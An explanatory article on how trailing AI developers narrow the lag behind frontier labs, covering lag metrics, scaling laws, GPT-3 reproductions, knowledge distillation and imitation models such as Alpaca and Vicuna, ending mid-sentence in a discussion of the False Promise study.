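# How trailing AI developers catch up: training on rivals' outputs, hiring their staff, and using published research and open models

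## What catching up means and how a lag is measured

A frontier developer is a company whose best AI model is currently among the most capable in the world. In late 2026 the leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba trail them, as do the French company Mistral AI and some large American companies, including Meta. A fast follower is a trailing company that reaches a capability soon after the leader, partly by using what the leader has shown or released. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the developer that first had it to others.

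Trailing developers have stayed within months of the frontier on far smaller budgets. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the AI research institute Epoch AI. How long trailing developers can keep this up affects whether one developer could gain lasting control over AI and, through it, over much else. A company that wanted to use its models to dominate others would have little time to do so if rivals had similar models six months later. But AI is beginning to speed up AI research, and a leader whose best models stay out of rivals' reach might widen a lead of months until nobody could catch up.

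### How developers make a model, and what outsiders can see

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what text it produces from a given input. Developers set these numbers in stages. In pretraining, a program runs the model over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has the model assign a probability to every possible next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a much smaller collection of example questions paired with the answers the model should give. For Olmo 3, an openly documented American model, that collection came to 20 billion tokens, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for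 Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter article by someone who worked on the model.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem or a programming job, a checker scores them, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Since OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, developers have used this stage to produce reasoning models, which write step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace, before their final answer. Most of the computation in this stage goes into generating the attempts, and Interconnects stresses that the model must generate them itself because a rival's answers cannot replace them.

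All the stages use compute, the computing power that developers also need for experiments and for serving customers. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its training reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, compared with about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). Epoch AI finds that most of the compute AI companies buy goes to experiments to discover which methods work, rather than to final training runs. A follower that learns from others which methods work saves some of that expense.

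How much a trailing developer can learn from a rival's model depends on how the model is released. Most businesses use a closed model through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a company's model and receives answers. The API returns only the written answer. The developer keeps the weights, training data and code, and generally also the probabilities that the model gave to the words it did not choose. Distillation in the strict sense, training one model (the student) to imitate the probabilities of another (the teacher), is therefore impossible through an API, as Interconnects points out. The student can only train on the teacher's written outputs, which is what most people now mean by distillation. Leading companies also hide the reasoning trace by default. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, compute every probability, read the whole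 trace and train the model further, and the developer cannot withdraw the downloaded copies. The developer may still keep its data and code private, and neither kind of release includes the long record of failed experiments, which is known mostly to the developer's staff.

### The routes, and what is not a route

A follower can draw on four main things: rivals' published research, their openly released models, their former employees, and their models' outputs. Pilz and colleagues add industrial espionage, including theft of model weights. These routes overlap. A researcher who changes employers knows which published ideas turned out to work, and a follower can train an open-weight model further or use its outputs to train another model.

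Knowing that something can be done also helps trailing developers a good deal. After DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 greatly improved the prediction of protein shapes, a small academic team built its own program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, working from little more than a high-level description of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold came close to matching AlphaFold 2, with an average accuracy score of about 80% compared with about 90%, by Epoch AI's reading.

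Copying is different from inventing methods independently or buying more compute. Elon Musk's company xAI is a fair example of buying more compute. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than seven times its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released the following month, though both estimates are speculative. Grok 4 scored slightly lower than GPT-5. Copying is not a plausible main explanation for a model trained with that much compute.

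There is also a general fall in costs, which helps everyone and is easy to mistake for imitation. Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts it into operations on the hardware of the day, and f_a converts those operations into performance with the algorithms of the day. Both functions improve over time. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test; by 2021 it cost $5. This has two consequences. Any given level of performance comes within reach of smaller budgets, which the paper calls the access effect, and any given budget buys more performance, which it calls the performance effect. Under the first, followers reach yesterday's frontier. Under the second, the biggest spender moves on to a new one, and if everybody shares equally in the improvements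 it stays ahead.

The general fall in compute requirements may not explain the short lags by itself. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that such estimates are very uncertain. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level in about two years if the requirement fell threefold a year, or in one year if it fell tenfold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 caught up faster. It appeared in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, with roughly an eleventh of the estimated training compute. Epoch AI scores it at 148 and GPT-5 at 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Something besides the general trend probably helped, but this inference is weak because the compute figure for GPT-5 is little better than a guess and because published research drives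 much of the trend.

To narrow the gap, a route also has to help the follower more than it helps the leader, a condition Epoch AI rightly emphasizes. Frontier developers read DeepSeek's papers too, and they hire from other developers. If a technique helps both sides equally, it leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged.

### Defining the lag

Let C_L(t) stand for the leader's capability at time t and C_F(t) for the follower's. The lag L is the number that satisfies

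C_F(t) = C_L(t − L).

A lag of L means the follower is now where the leader was a time L ago. Suppose a leader scores 100 on some index at the start and gains 6 points a year. After twelve months it finds a better method and gains 14 points a year from then on. A follower repeats the leader's path exactly six months late.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
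| 12 | 106 | 103 | 3 | 6 |
| 15 | 109.5 | 104.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 18 | 113 | 106 | 7 | 6 |
| 24 | 120 | 113 | 7 | 6 |

The lag doesn't change, but the gap in capability more than doubles because the leader now makes more progress in six months. The lag can also shrink without the follower gaining any ground. If the new method is public and both companies adopt it in month 12, the gap stays at 3 points, but the lag drops to about two and a half months because the leader now gains 3 points in that time.

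The two rates in the example come from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Three of the four capability measures it examined show such a speed-up. A lag of a few months therefore represents a larger gap in capability than it used to.

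A follower's capability rises in steps, because companies release models at intervals, and between its releases the lag grows by one day every day. Epoch AI therefore averages the lag over many days. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The result depends a good deal on how strictly "significantly" is defined. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on resampled test results and counted the open-weight model as level if it won in at least 5% of the recalculations. This lenient rule gives an average lag of four months, while requiring an outright higher score gives six.

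Any such figure measures how long ago leaders reached the level that followers have reached now. Nobody can know how long followers will take to reach today's frontier until they do. The figure also depends on which developers are compared. Open-weight models are a convenient but imperfect stand-in for followers, because Alibaba keeps its best models closed and OpenAI, a leader, has released open-weight models.

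A single number also hides how a lag varies between skills. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Kimi K3 was therefore ahead, about level or well behind, depending on the rival and the tests chosen. Moonshot chose the benchmarks itself, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, plausibly because their makers tune them harder for the public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they are also further behind in hacking skills than on the general index. Matching the leader also shows very little on a test where scores are already near the maximum, such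 as reading handwritten digits, which programs could do with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s.

### Matching, overtaking, and models nobody else can use

People often conflate three questions about catching up: whether a follower can match a capability the leader already has, whether it can overtake the leader, and whether it can stay close to models the leader has not released.

Matching is the easiest form of catching up, since falling costs and all the routes help with it. Even so, the lag has a minimum. A follower that understood a new model's methods perfectly on the day of release would still have to train its own model. Epoch AI assumes this would take three months, during which the leader would keep advancing. Working out the methods would take additional time.

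A developer overtakes the leader when it reaches a level the leader has never had, so no positive lag L satisfies the equation. Epoch AI argues that copying methods and training on rivals' outputs mainly help a company get close to the frontier, and that a developer short of compute could pass it only through its own innovations, though getting close makes that last step easier. An Interconnects article questions whether a student model must stay behind the teacher model whose outputs it trains on. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once outperformed the larger Claude Opus, and the article credits much of this to training on Opus inside the company. The example shows that a student can surpass its teacher, but it is weaker evidence about rivals, because Anthropic had full access to the teacher and the compute to go further, and an outsider with an API account has neither.

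Counting unreleased models makes the lag longer. If a leader finishes its models D months before releasing them, a follower that is L months behind the public frontier is L + D months behind the actual frontier. If the invented leader delays release by four months, its follower at month 24 trails by ten months and nearly 12 points, rather than the six months and 7 points shown in the table.

In 2026 such delays became policy. Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview in April because of the model's skill at hacking, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported. In August the company disclosed that its staff were making heavy use of another model, "Model 2", for coding and generating data, and that it had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By November some employees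 of OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. A leader that keeps a model internal can train its next models on that model's outputs, which rivals cannot obtain by querying it. Rivals could still hire the leader's staff and read whatever it published. Public indices would still measure the distance to the last model that outsiders could test.

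## Open publication and its first closures, 2017 to 2023

Until about 2022, a company that wanted to catch up with a leading language model could learn most of the method by reading. Google, OpenAI and DeepMind (a British AI company that Google owned) published papers on their best models. These papers usually gave the architecture (how the model arranges its calculations), the training objective, and how performance changed as the model grew. They left out most of the data, the failed experiments, and much of the engineering that keeps hundreds or thousands of chips working together. A follower still had to pay for its own data, experiments and engineering, as well as the compute.

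### The Transformer

In June 2017 Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer, the architecture on which developers have built nearly all large language models since. Most of the authors worked at Google, and their immediate aim was better machine translation. Older translation systems read a sentence one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before it. During training, a Transformer handles all the words at once. For every token it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens it may look at, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In matrix form,

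Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V,

where d_k is the length of a key and softmax is the function that produces the weights. Graphics chips (GPUs) can do this for all tokens in parallel, which makes training much faster.

"Attention Is All You Need" gave nearly all the details needed to reproduce its method. It named the training data, a standard collection of 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, listed the layer sizes and the learning-rate formula, and reported variants that did worse. The researchers also released their code. Their larger model beat every earlier English–German system by more than two points on BLEU, a standard score for translations. It took three and a half days to train on one machine with eight GPUs, so any competent rival could check the method within a week.

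Of Google's rivals, OpenAI benefited most from the Transformer, which it used to build its GPT series. By early 2020, various developers had increased the size of Transformer language models from 100 million parameters to 17 billion.

### Scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a paper mostly from OpenAI, examined how much larger models could usefully get. It found that loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text, falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same fraction. A developer can therefore train some small models, fit a curve and predict how good a large one will be before paying for it. The paper also reported that details such as the network's depth and width hardly matter, so developers who read it had much less to test.

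But its advice to train very large models on fairly little data was wrong. In March 2022 DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which found, from training over 400 models, that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the mistake to extrapolating from the early part of training runs instead of from finished ones, and puts the corrected rule at about 20 tokens per parameter.

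The difference is large. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly

C ≈ 6ND

operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter, which comes to about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Putting D = 20N into the formula gives C = 120N², so the same compute would have been better spent on a model of about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. DeepMind tested the rule by training a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as its own 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and even a 530-billion-parameter model, Megatron-Turing NLG, on a wide range of tests.

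Readers got this rule without training 400 models themselves. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 set of case studies for Rethink Priorities, estimates that the rule cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by a factor of about three. But OpenAI and Google could read about the rule too, so it did little to narrow the gap between them and other developers.

### GPT-3 and its reproductions

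GPT-3 is the best-documented case of followers working from a paper. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described a model ten times larger than any earlier one of its type. The model could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. The paper gave the number of layers, the batch size, the learning rate and the rounded proportions of the training mixture: 60% filtered web pages, 22% pages that people had linked to, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. It identified two of the data sets only as "Books1" and "Books2", "internet-based books corpora", and the hardware only as V100 chips in part of a Microsoft cluster. OpenAI sold access to the model through an API but did not release its weights.

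Developers in several countries then built models of the same kind.

| Model | Developer | Paper | Parameters | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Team using Huawei's chips, China | April 2021 | up to 200 billion | Chinese |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, an independent research collective | April 2022 | 20 billion | mainly English |
| OPT-175B | Meta, US | May 2022 | 175 billion | mainly English |
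| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, China | October 2022 | 130 billion | English and Chinese |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international project begun in France | November 2022 | 176 billion | 46, plus 13 programming languages |

*PanGu-α* (2021) cites GPT-3's performance as its starting point, and its team trained the model on 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text with 2,048 Ascend processors. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) released what was then, to their knowledge, the largest dense language model with public weights, though it was far smaller than GPT-3. BLOOM depended on a public grant of time on a French supercomputer. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered for the project and that hundreds contributed directly.

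Meta was the only developer that tried to copy GPT-3 closely and succeeded. It did so in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper by Rethink Priorities' count. Meta's model, OPT-175B, was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, which only just meets Cottier's admittedly arbitrary standard for "equally good".

Rethink Priorities concludes that the delay came mainly from a lack of compute, and then from a lack of people who knew how to train models at this scale. Secrets about the algorithm had little to do with it. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of GPT-3's class built in those two years came from a company with more than $10 million or a partnership that included one. He estimates that publishing all the training settings saves a follower about 8% of the total compute bill (plausibly 1% to 20%). EleutherAI may have saved a month by reusing GPT-3's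 settings, and lost about two months because nobody had released suitable training code.

Meta's experience shows what the money was spent on. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta largely followed GPT-3's published settings and trained on 992 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers took more than 100 machines out of service. The loss also diverged several times, meaning that the model abruptly got worse, so they lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier saved copy. They tried a different optimizer in the middle of the run, but progress stalled and they switched back.

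Zhipu AI, now one of China's leading followers, ran into the same trouble. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, complained that OpenAI had not made clear how to train such a model. More than 30 of their preliminary trials failed, and they spent months investigating sudden jumps in the loss. They found that training usually collapsed a few steps after a spike in the gradients, the values used to adjust each parameter. The spikes mostly arose in the layer that converts tokens into numbers, and shrinking that layer's gradients to a tenth of their size removed most of the spikes. The final run, from May to July 2022, had only three late divergences, and the finished model outscored GPT-3 on many English tests.

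Meta and Zhipu AI then published what they had learned, including training logs and code, so later developers could read much of what OpenAI had left out. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which each released tool, data set or smaller model makes it easier to build the next large model.

Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, Meta's later model. Including experiments and failed attempts, the totals are $49 million and $6 million. Much of Meta's saving came from buying newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used. OpenAI's total was about four times the cost of its final run, and Meta's was about three and a half times. If these estimates are right, reading the GPT-3 paper did not spare Meta most of the trial and error. However, the estimate for GPT-3's total ranges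 from $15 million to $130 million, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Knowing that something works

DeepMind moved much faster than Meta. It produced Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and Gopher was the better model. Rethink Priorities argues that DeepMind and Google's own AI teams already had the chips, engineers and data, but weren't yet convinced that models like GPT-3 were useful and that making them larger would predictably make them better. For well-equipped rivals, the result in OpenAI's papers may therefore have been more valuable than the instructions. Cottier guesses that without those papers another developer would have needed about six months to make the same discovery, with a range of one to 18 months.

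DeepMind did not publish anything about Gopher until December 2021. To outsiders the lag looked like 19 months when it had really been seven.

A case from biology illustrates the same point better, because the followers finished before the leader published. Academics built RoseTTAFold, a protein program that nearly matched DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. They knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention, that it worked from sets of related protein sequences, and that a single trained system went from sequences to a structure. According to Epoch AI, they did not know the specific architecture, the loss functions or the training methods. The papers on both programs appeared on July 15, 2021, about seven months after DeepMind had shown its results. RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2 on TM-score, a scale where 100 means that the predicted shape matches the real one perfectly. Epoch AI read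 both scores off a chart, and estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much training compute.

The academics had both a sketch of the design and proof that the problem could be solved, and nobody can say how much each helped. They also fell ten points short. Still, the result suggests that withholding a paper for half a year does not stop a capable team that has seen the demonstration.

Economists call it a spillover when one firm's research benefits another that did not pay for it, and they have tried to measure spillovers across whole industries. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen set out a widely used approach in 2013. A rival's research can help a firm by producing knowledge and hurt it by producing better competing products. To separate the two effects, they measured how close firms are in technology, using their patents, and how close they are in the markets where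 they sell. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%.

This relationship supports the modest claim that firms gain from research they did not fund, but that this is normally no substitute for doing their own. If it also held for very large changes, a tenfold increase in other firms' research would make a firm worth 1.6 to 2 times as much, well short of ten times. Epoch AI similarly doubts that spillovers could make up for having a tenth of the compute. I would not rely on the 1.6 to 2 figure for AI, because it measures market value rather than capability and the relationship comes from ordinary differences between firms, not tenfold ones. It also combines the effect of published papers with those of hiring, gossip and everything else.

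### Who gains when methods spread

A paper that anyone can read also helps the richest developer. Pilz and colleagues illustrate their access and performance effects with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, who each keep spending the same amount while methods and chips improve. Invented numbers make the argument easier to check. Let a model's score be

p = 10 × log₁₀(e × i),

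where i is the developer's training budget in dollars and e is how many times more a dollar buys than it did at the start. Suppose that e grows tenfold every two years, and that some new capability needs a score of 100.

| Year | Leader ($1 billion) | Second company ($100 million) | University ($1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| 4 | 110 | 100 | 80 |
| 8 | 130 | 120 | 100 |

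The leader gets the capability in year 2, the second company in year 4 and the university in year 8. By then the leader is at 130, and nobody has gained on it even though everyone has the capability.

The example assumes that all three learn of each improvement at once. Suppose instead that the follower learns of it d years late. If the leader's budget is R times the follower's, and e grows by a factor g each year, the lag is

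L = d + log R / log g.

Here R is 10 and g is about 3.2, so the lag is two years even if the delay, d, is zero. Keeping every method secret for a year would add one year. Epoch AI points out that some improvements, including the Transformer, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so the formula may underestimate the lag.

Pilz and colleagues then drop the assumption of constant budgets. The largest investors had been doubling their spending on training compute every two years. If the leader in the table did the same while the others kept their budgets constant, its lead over the second company in year 4 would be 16 points instead of 10.

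GPT-3's history fits this fairly well. The cost of reaching its level fell steeply in two years, but by the time Meta reached that level, Google already had PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues acknowledged was generally better. The history fits less well with the prediction that the biggest spenders discover new capabilities first, because Google could have afforded to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. A company with the most compute can get to a capability first only if it chooses to use its compute that way.

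### GPT-4 and the turn to secrecy

In late 2022 Cottier gave a 70% chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models. He expected them to want to protect their lead and commercial secrets, avoid attention from regulators, and limit misuse.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, does not disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute or training method, or how the company built the data set. It cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as the reasons. OpenAI did not say how much weight each reason carried, and it is hard for outsiders to tell, since withholding the details serves both. The company promised to give more details to third parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

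The report still told rivals some useful things. GPT-4 was a Transformer that OpenAI had trained to predict the next token and then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of answers guide the training. OpenAI had also predicted the model's final loss accurately by fitting the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. In this formula C is training compute, and c is the loss that remains however much compute the developer adds. A competitor could not reconstruct GPT-4 from this, but it could conclude that scaling still worked and that careful small experiments could guide a very expensive run. The scores showed how much there was to gain. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. If Cottier is right about what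 held Google and DeepMind back in 2020, OpenAI was still giving away the kind of information that had mattered most to its strongest rivals. Smaller followers lost more, because they had relied on published settings.

Google, which had published the Transformer with its code, also became more guarded. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told staff in February that the company would share papers only after it had turned the work into products. By late 2023, Pilz and colleagues judged that efficiency improvements were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. Chinese developers, especially DeepSeek, later published much of what the American leaders had stopped publishing.

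## Imitating ChatGPT from its answers, 2022 to 2024

In March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 without describing how it had made the model, Stanford academics showed how cheaply an outsider could buy an OpenAI model's answers and train another model on them. Companies had first trained one model on another to make smaller versions of their own models.

### Distillation in the strict sense

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name. The three researchers worked at Google, where the most accurate systems were often too expensive to run for large numbers of users. Building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators, they trained a small student model to imitate a large teacher, or the averaged predictions of several.

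A language model computes a score for every word in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(v_i / T) / Σ_j exp(v_j / T)

Here v_i is the teacher's score for word i, p_i is the probability it gives that word, and the sum runs over every word j in the vocabulary. T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even but keeps them in the same order. The student has its own scores, and the same formula at the same temperature turns them into probabilities q_i. Training then minimizes

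L = (1 − α) T² (−Σ_i p_i log q_i) + α (−log r_c).

The first part is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. In the second part, c is the correct word according to the training data, and r_c is the student's probability for it at temperature 1. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when it was fairly small. The factor T² compensates for raising the temperature, which weakens the first part's effect on the student by about the same factor.

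Suppose the sentence so far is "She poured the tea into the", and the vocabulary has only three words.

| Word | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 | What the written answer shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 5 | 88.0% | 57.4% | chosen |
| glass | 3 | 11.9% | 34.8% | not chosen |
| piano | −3 | 0.03% | 7.8% | not chosen |

The written answer shows the student only that "cup" was right, while the teacher's probabilities also show that "glass" would have been reasonable and "piano" absurd. Two students might both give "cup" 88%, but one divides the remainder as the teacher does and the other swaps the figures for "glass" and "piano". If the training target is just the word "cup", both have a loss of 0.13, so training doesn't correct the second student's mistake. If the target is the teacher's probabilities at temperature 1, the first student's loss is 0.37 and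 the second's is 1.08. The higher temperature is useful because the 0.03% for "piano" is otherwise too close to zero to affect training much.

Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another run, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they adjusted one number, which set its general tendency to answer "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

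### What a follower loses by working through an API

Google could do this because it owned both models. A customer of another company's API usually gets only the text. OpenAI's API was a partial exception. By December 2023 it could return probabilities for up to the five most likely tokens at each position, according to OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), and later software documentation lists a limit of 20. Even 20 is a tiny part of a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens. Matching probabilities directly also requires both models to split text into the same tokens, and rivals' models often don't.

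The text contains some of the missing information, because each answer is a random draw from the teacher's probabilities. A follower that asked for the next word in the tea sentence 100 times would see "glass" about 12 times. But it would need about 3,400 requests to see "piano" once, and a real answer involves hundreds of these word choices.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, had worked out what this means for whole sentences. Let x be a sentence to translate, P(y | x) the teacher's probability for a translation y, and Q(y | x) the student's. Matching the teacher fully would mean minimizing

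−Σ_y P(y | x) log Q(y | x)

over every possible translation, which is far too many to compute. They kept only one translation, ŷ, the best one that a search through the teacher's likeliest outputs could find. The loss then becomes −log Q(ŷ | x), which is ordinary training on the teacher's written text. It seems a crude substitute, since a single top translation typically held only about 1% of the teacher's probability in English–German.

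Training the student on the teacher's translations worked better than matching the teacher's probabilities word by word. When the student wrote its most likely word at each step, word-by-word matching raised its English–German score by 0.7 BLEU points, and training on the teacher's translations raised it by 4.2. When the student searched through several candidate sentences, the gains shrank to 0.1 and 1.4 points. Kim and Rush suggest that a small student does better if it learns only the teacher's preferred translations instead of spreading its capacity over all the possible ones. The method needs sentences for the teacher to translate but no human translations, so the survey *KD4MT* (2026) classes it as a way of producing more training data.

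A follower can do nearly as well without the probabilities if it can collect enough text. Kim and Rush had four million sentence pairs for one narrow task, but the people trying to copy ChatGPT had tens of thousands of examples to cover everything users ask.

### Self-Instruct, Alpaca and Vicuna

The first obstacle was finding enough questions. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write them, starting from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. In each round they showed GPT-3 eight tasks from the growing pool, asked it for new ones, had it produce an input and answer for each, and discarded any instruction too similar to an existing one. This gave 52,445 instructions, but in a sample of 200, an expert judged only 58% of the answers correct and acceptable.

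Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data. Its score on a benchmark of 119 language tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, almost level with the 40.8 of an early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human-written examples. Because GPT-3 had also been the teacher, the training could not have given it any knowledge it lacked. Before fine-tuning, it had mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text, and the examples taught it to follow instructions. A big jump after fine-tuning can therefore come from better use of existing abilities. Wang and colleagues also had a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, rewrite the answers, and the student trained on them did 10% better in human ratings.

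GPT-3 was OpenAI's own model, and Wang and colleagues had to fine-tune it through OpenAI's service. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and within about a week someone had leaked the weights. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford, in *Alpaca*, applied Wang and colleagues' method to LLaMA. Starting from the same 175 tasks, they had text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 instructions and answers for less than $500, then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. The training took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. Five of the students who made Alpaca then compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

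Alpaca's developers acknowledged that their test was small and that Alpaca made things up more often than the OpenAI model it was trained to imitate. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city had not been the capital for decades. They also limited Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using outputs from its models to develop competing ones.

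Vicuna followed less than three weeks later, from a group of American universities and one in Abu Dhabi. Its makers got their training data free, by taking about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. They used these to fine-tune the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA for about $300. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) announced that the model had reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. GPT-4 had graded both models' answers to 80 questions, with a maximum of ten points per answer. Vicuna's total was 638, which was 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

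LMSYS itself called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was poor at grading mathematics and code. Vicuna's 92% of ChatGPT's score was also much less impressive than it sounded. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 gave Vicuna 694 points and the original LLaMA 513, so a model that had no training in conversation and could barely hold one still got 74% of Vicuna's score.

Many people nevertheless concluded that the leaders had little to protect. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky saw Alpaca's low cost as a threat to companies like OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*. In early April a Google engineer, identified by Bloomberg as Luke Sernau, circulated a memo internally arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting competitive advantage. SemiAnalysis published the leaked text in May as *Google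 "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023), though it disagreed with the memo. The engineer argued that outsiders were achieving things "with $100 and 13B params that we struggle with at $10M and 540B", and cited Koala, a model similar to Alpaca from the University of California, Berkeley. People who compared Koala with ChatGPT preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time.

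These prices, a few hundred dollars, covered only the fine-tuning of a base model that Meta had already trained and whose weights were in circulation. By LMSYS's figures, Meta had used 82,000 GPU-hours to train the smallest LLaMA, while fine-tuning Alpaca took 24. At the rate the Stanford team paid, Meta's training run would have cost up to about $340,000, not counting staff, data and failed experiments.

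### The False Promise study

In May 2023 the team that had made Koala challenged the enthusiasm for models like their own in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They trained a series of imitation models, varying the size of the base model and the amount of ChatGPT text. The base models were OpenAI's older GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion. The imitation data ranged from 300,000 to 150 million tokens.

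They built two collections. The broad one combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from an existing research data set, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. The narrow one had about 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of facts found in Wikipedia.

About 70 crowd workers then compared the models trained on the broad collection with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers were surprised at how good the models seemed, but the ratings soon stopped improving as they added more ChatGPT text. Broad imitation also failed to raise accuracy on any of the automatic benchmarks they tried, including MMLU, a set of exam questions in many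 subjects, and HumanEval, a test of writing code, and it made the models worse on some of them.

The results on Natural Questions, as the percentage of correct answers, show how much the choice of data mattered. ChatGPT itself scored 31.

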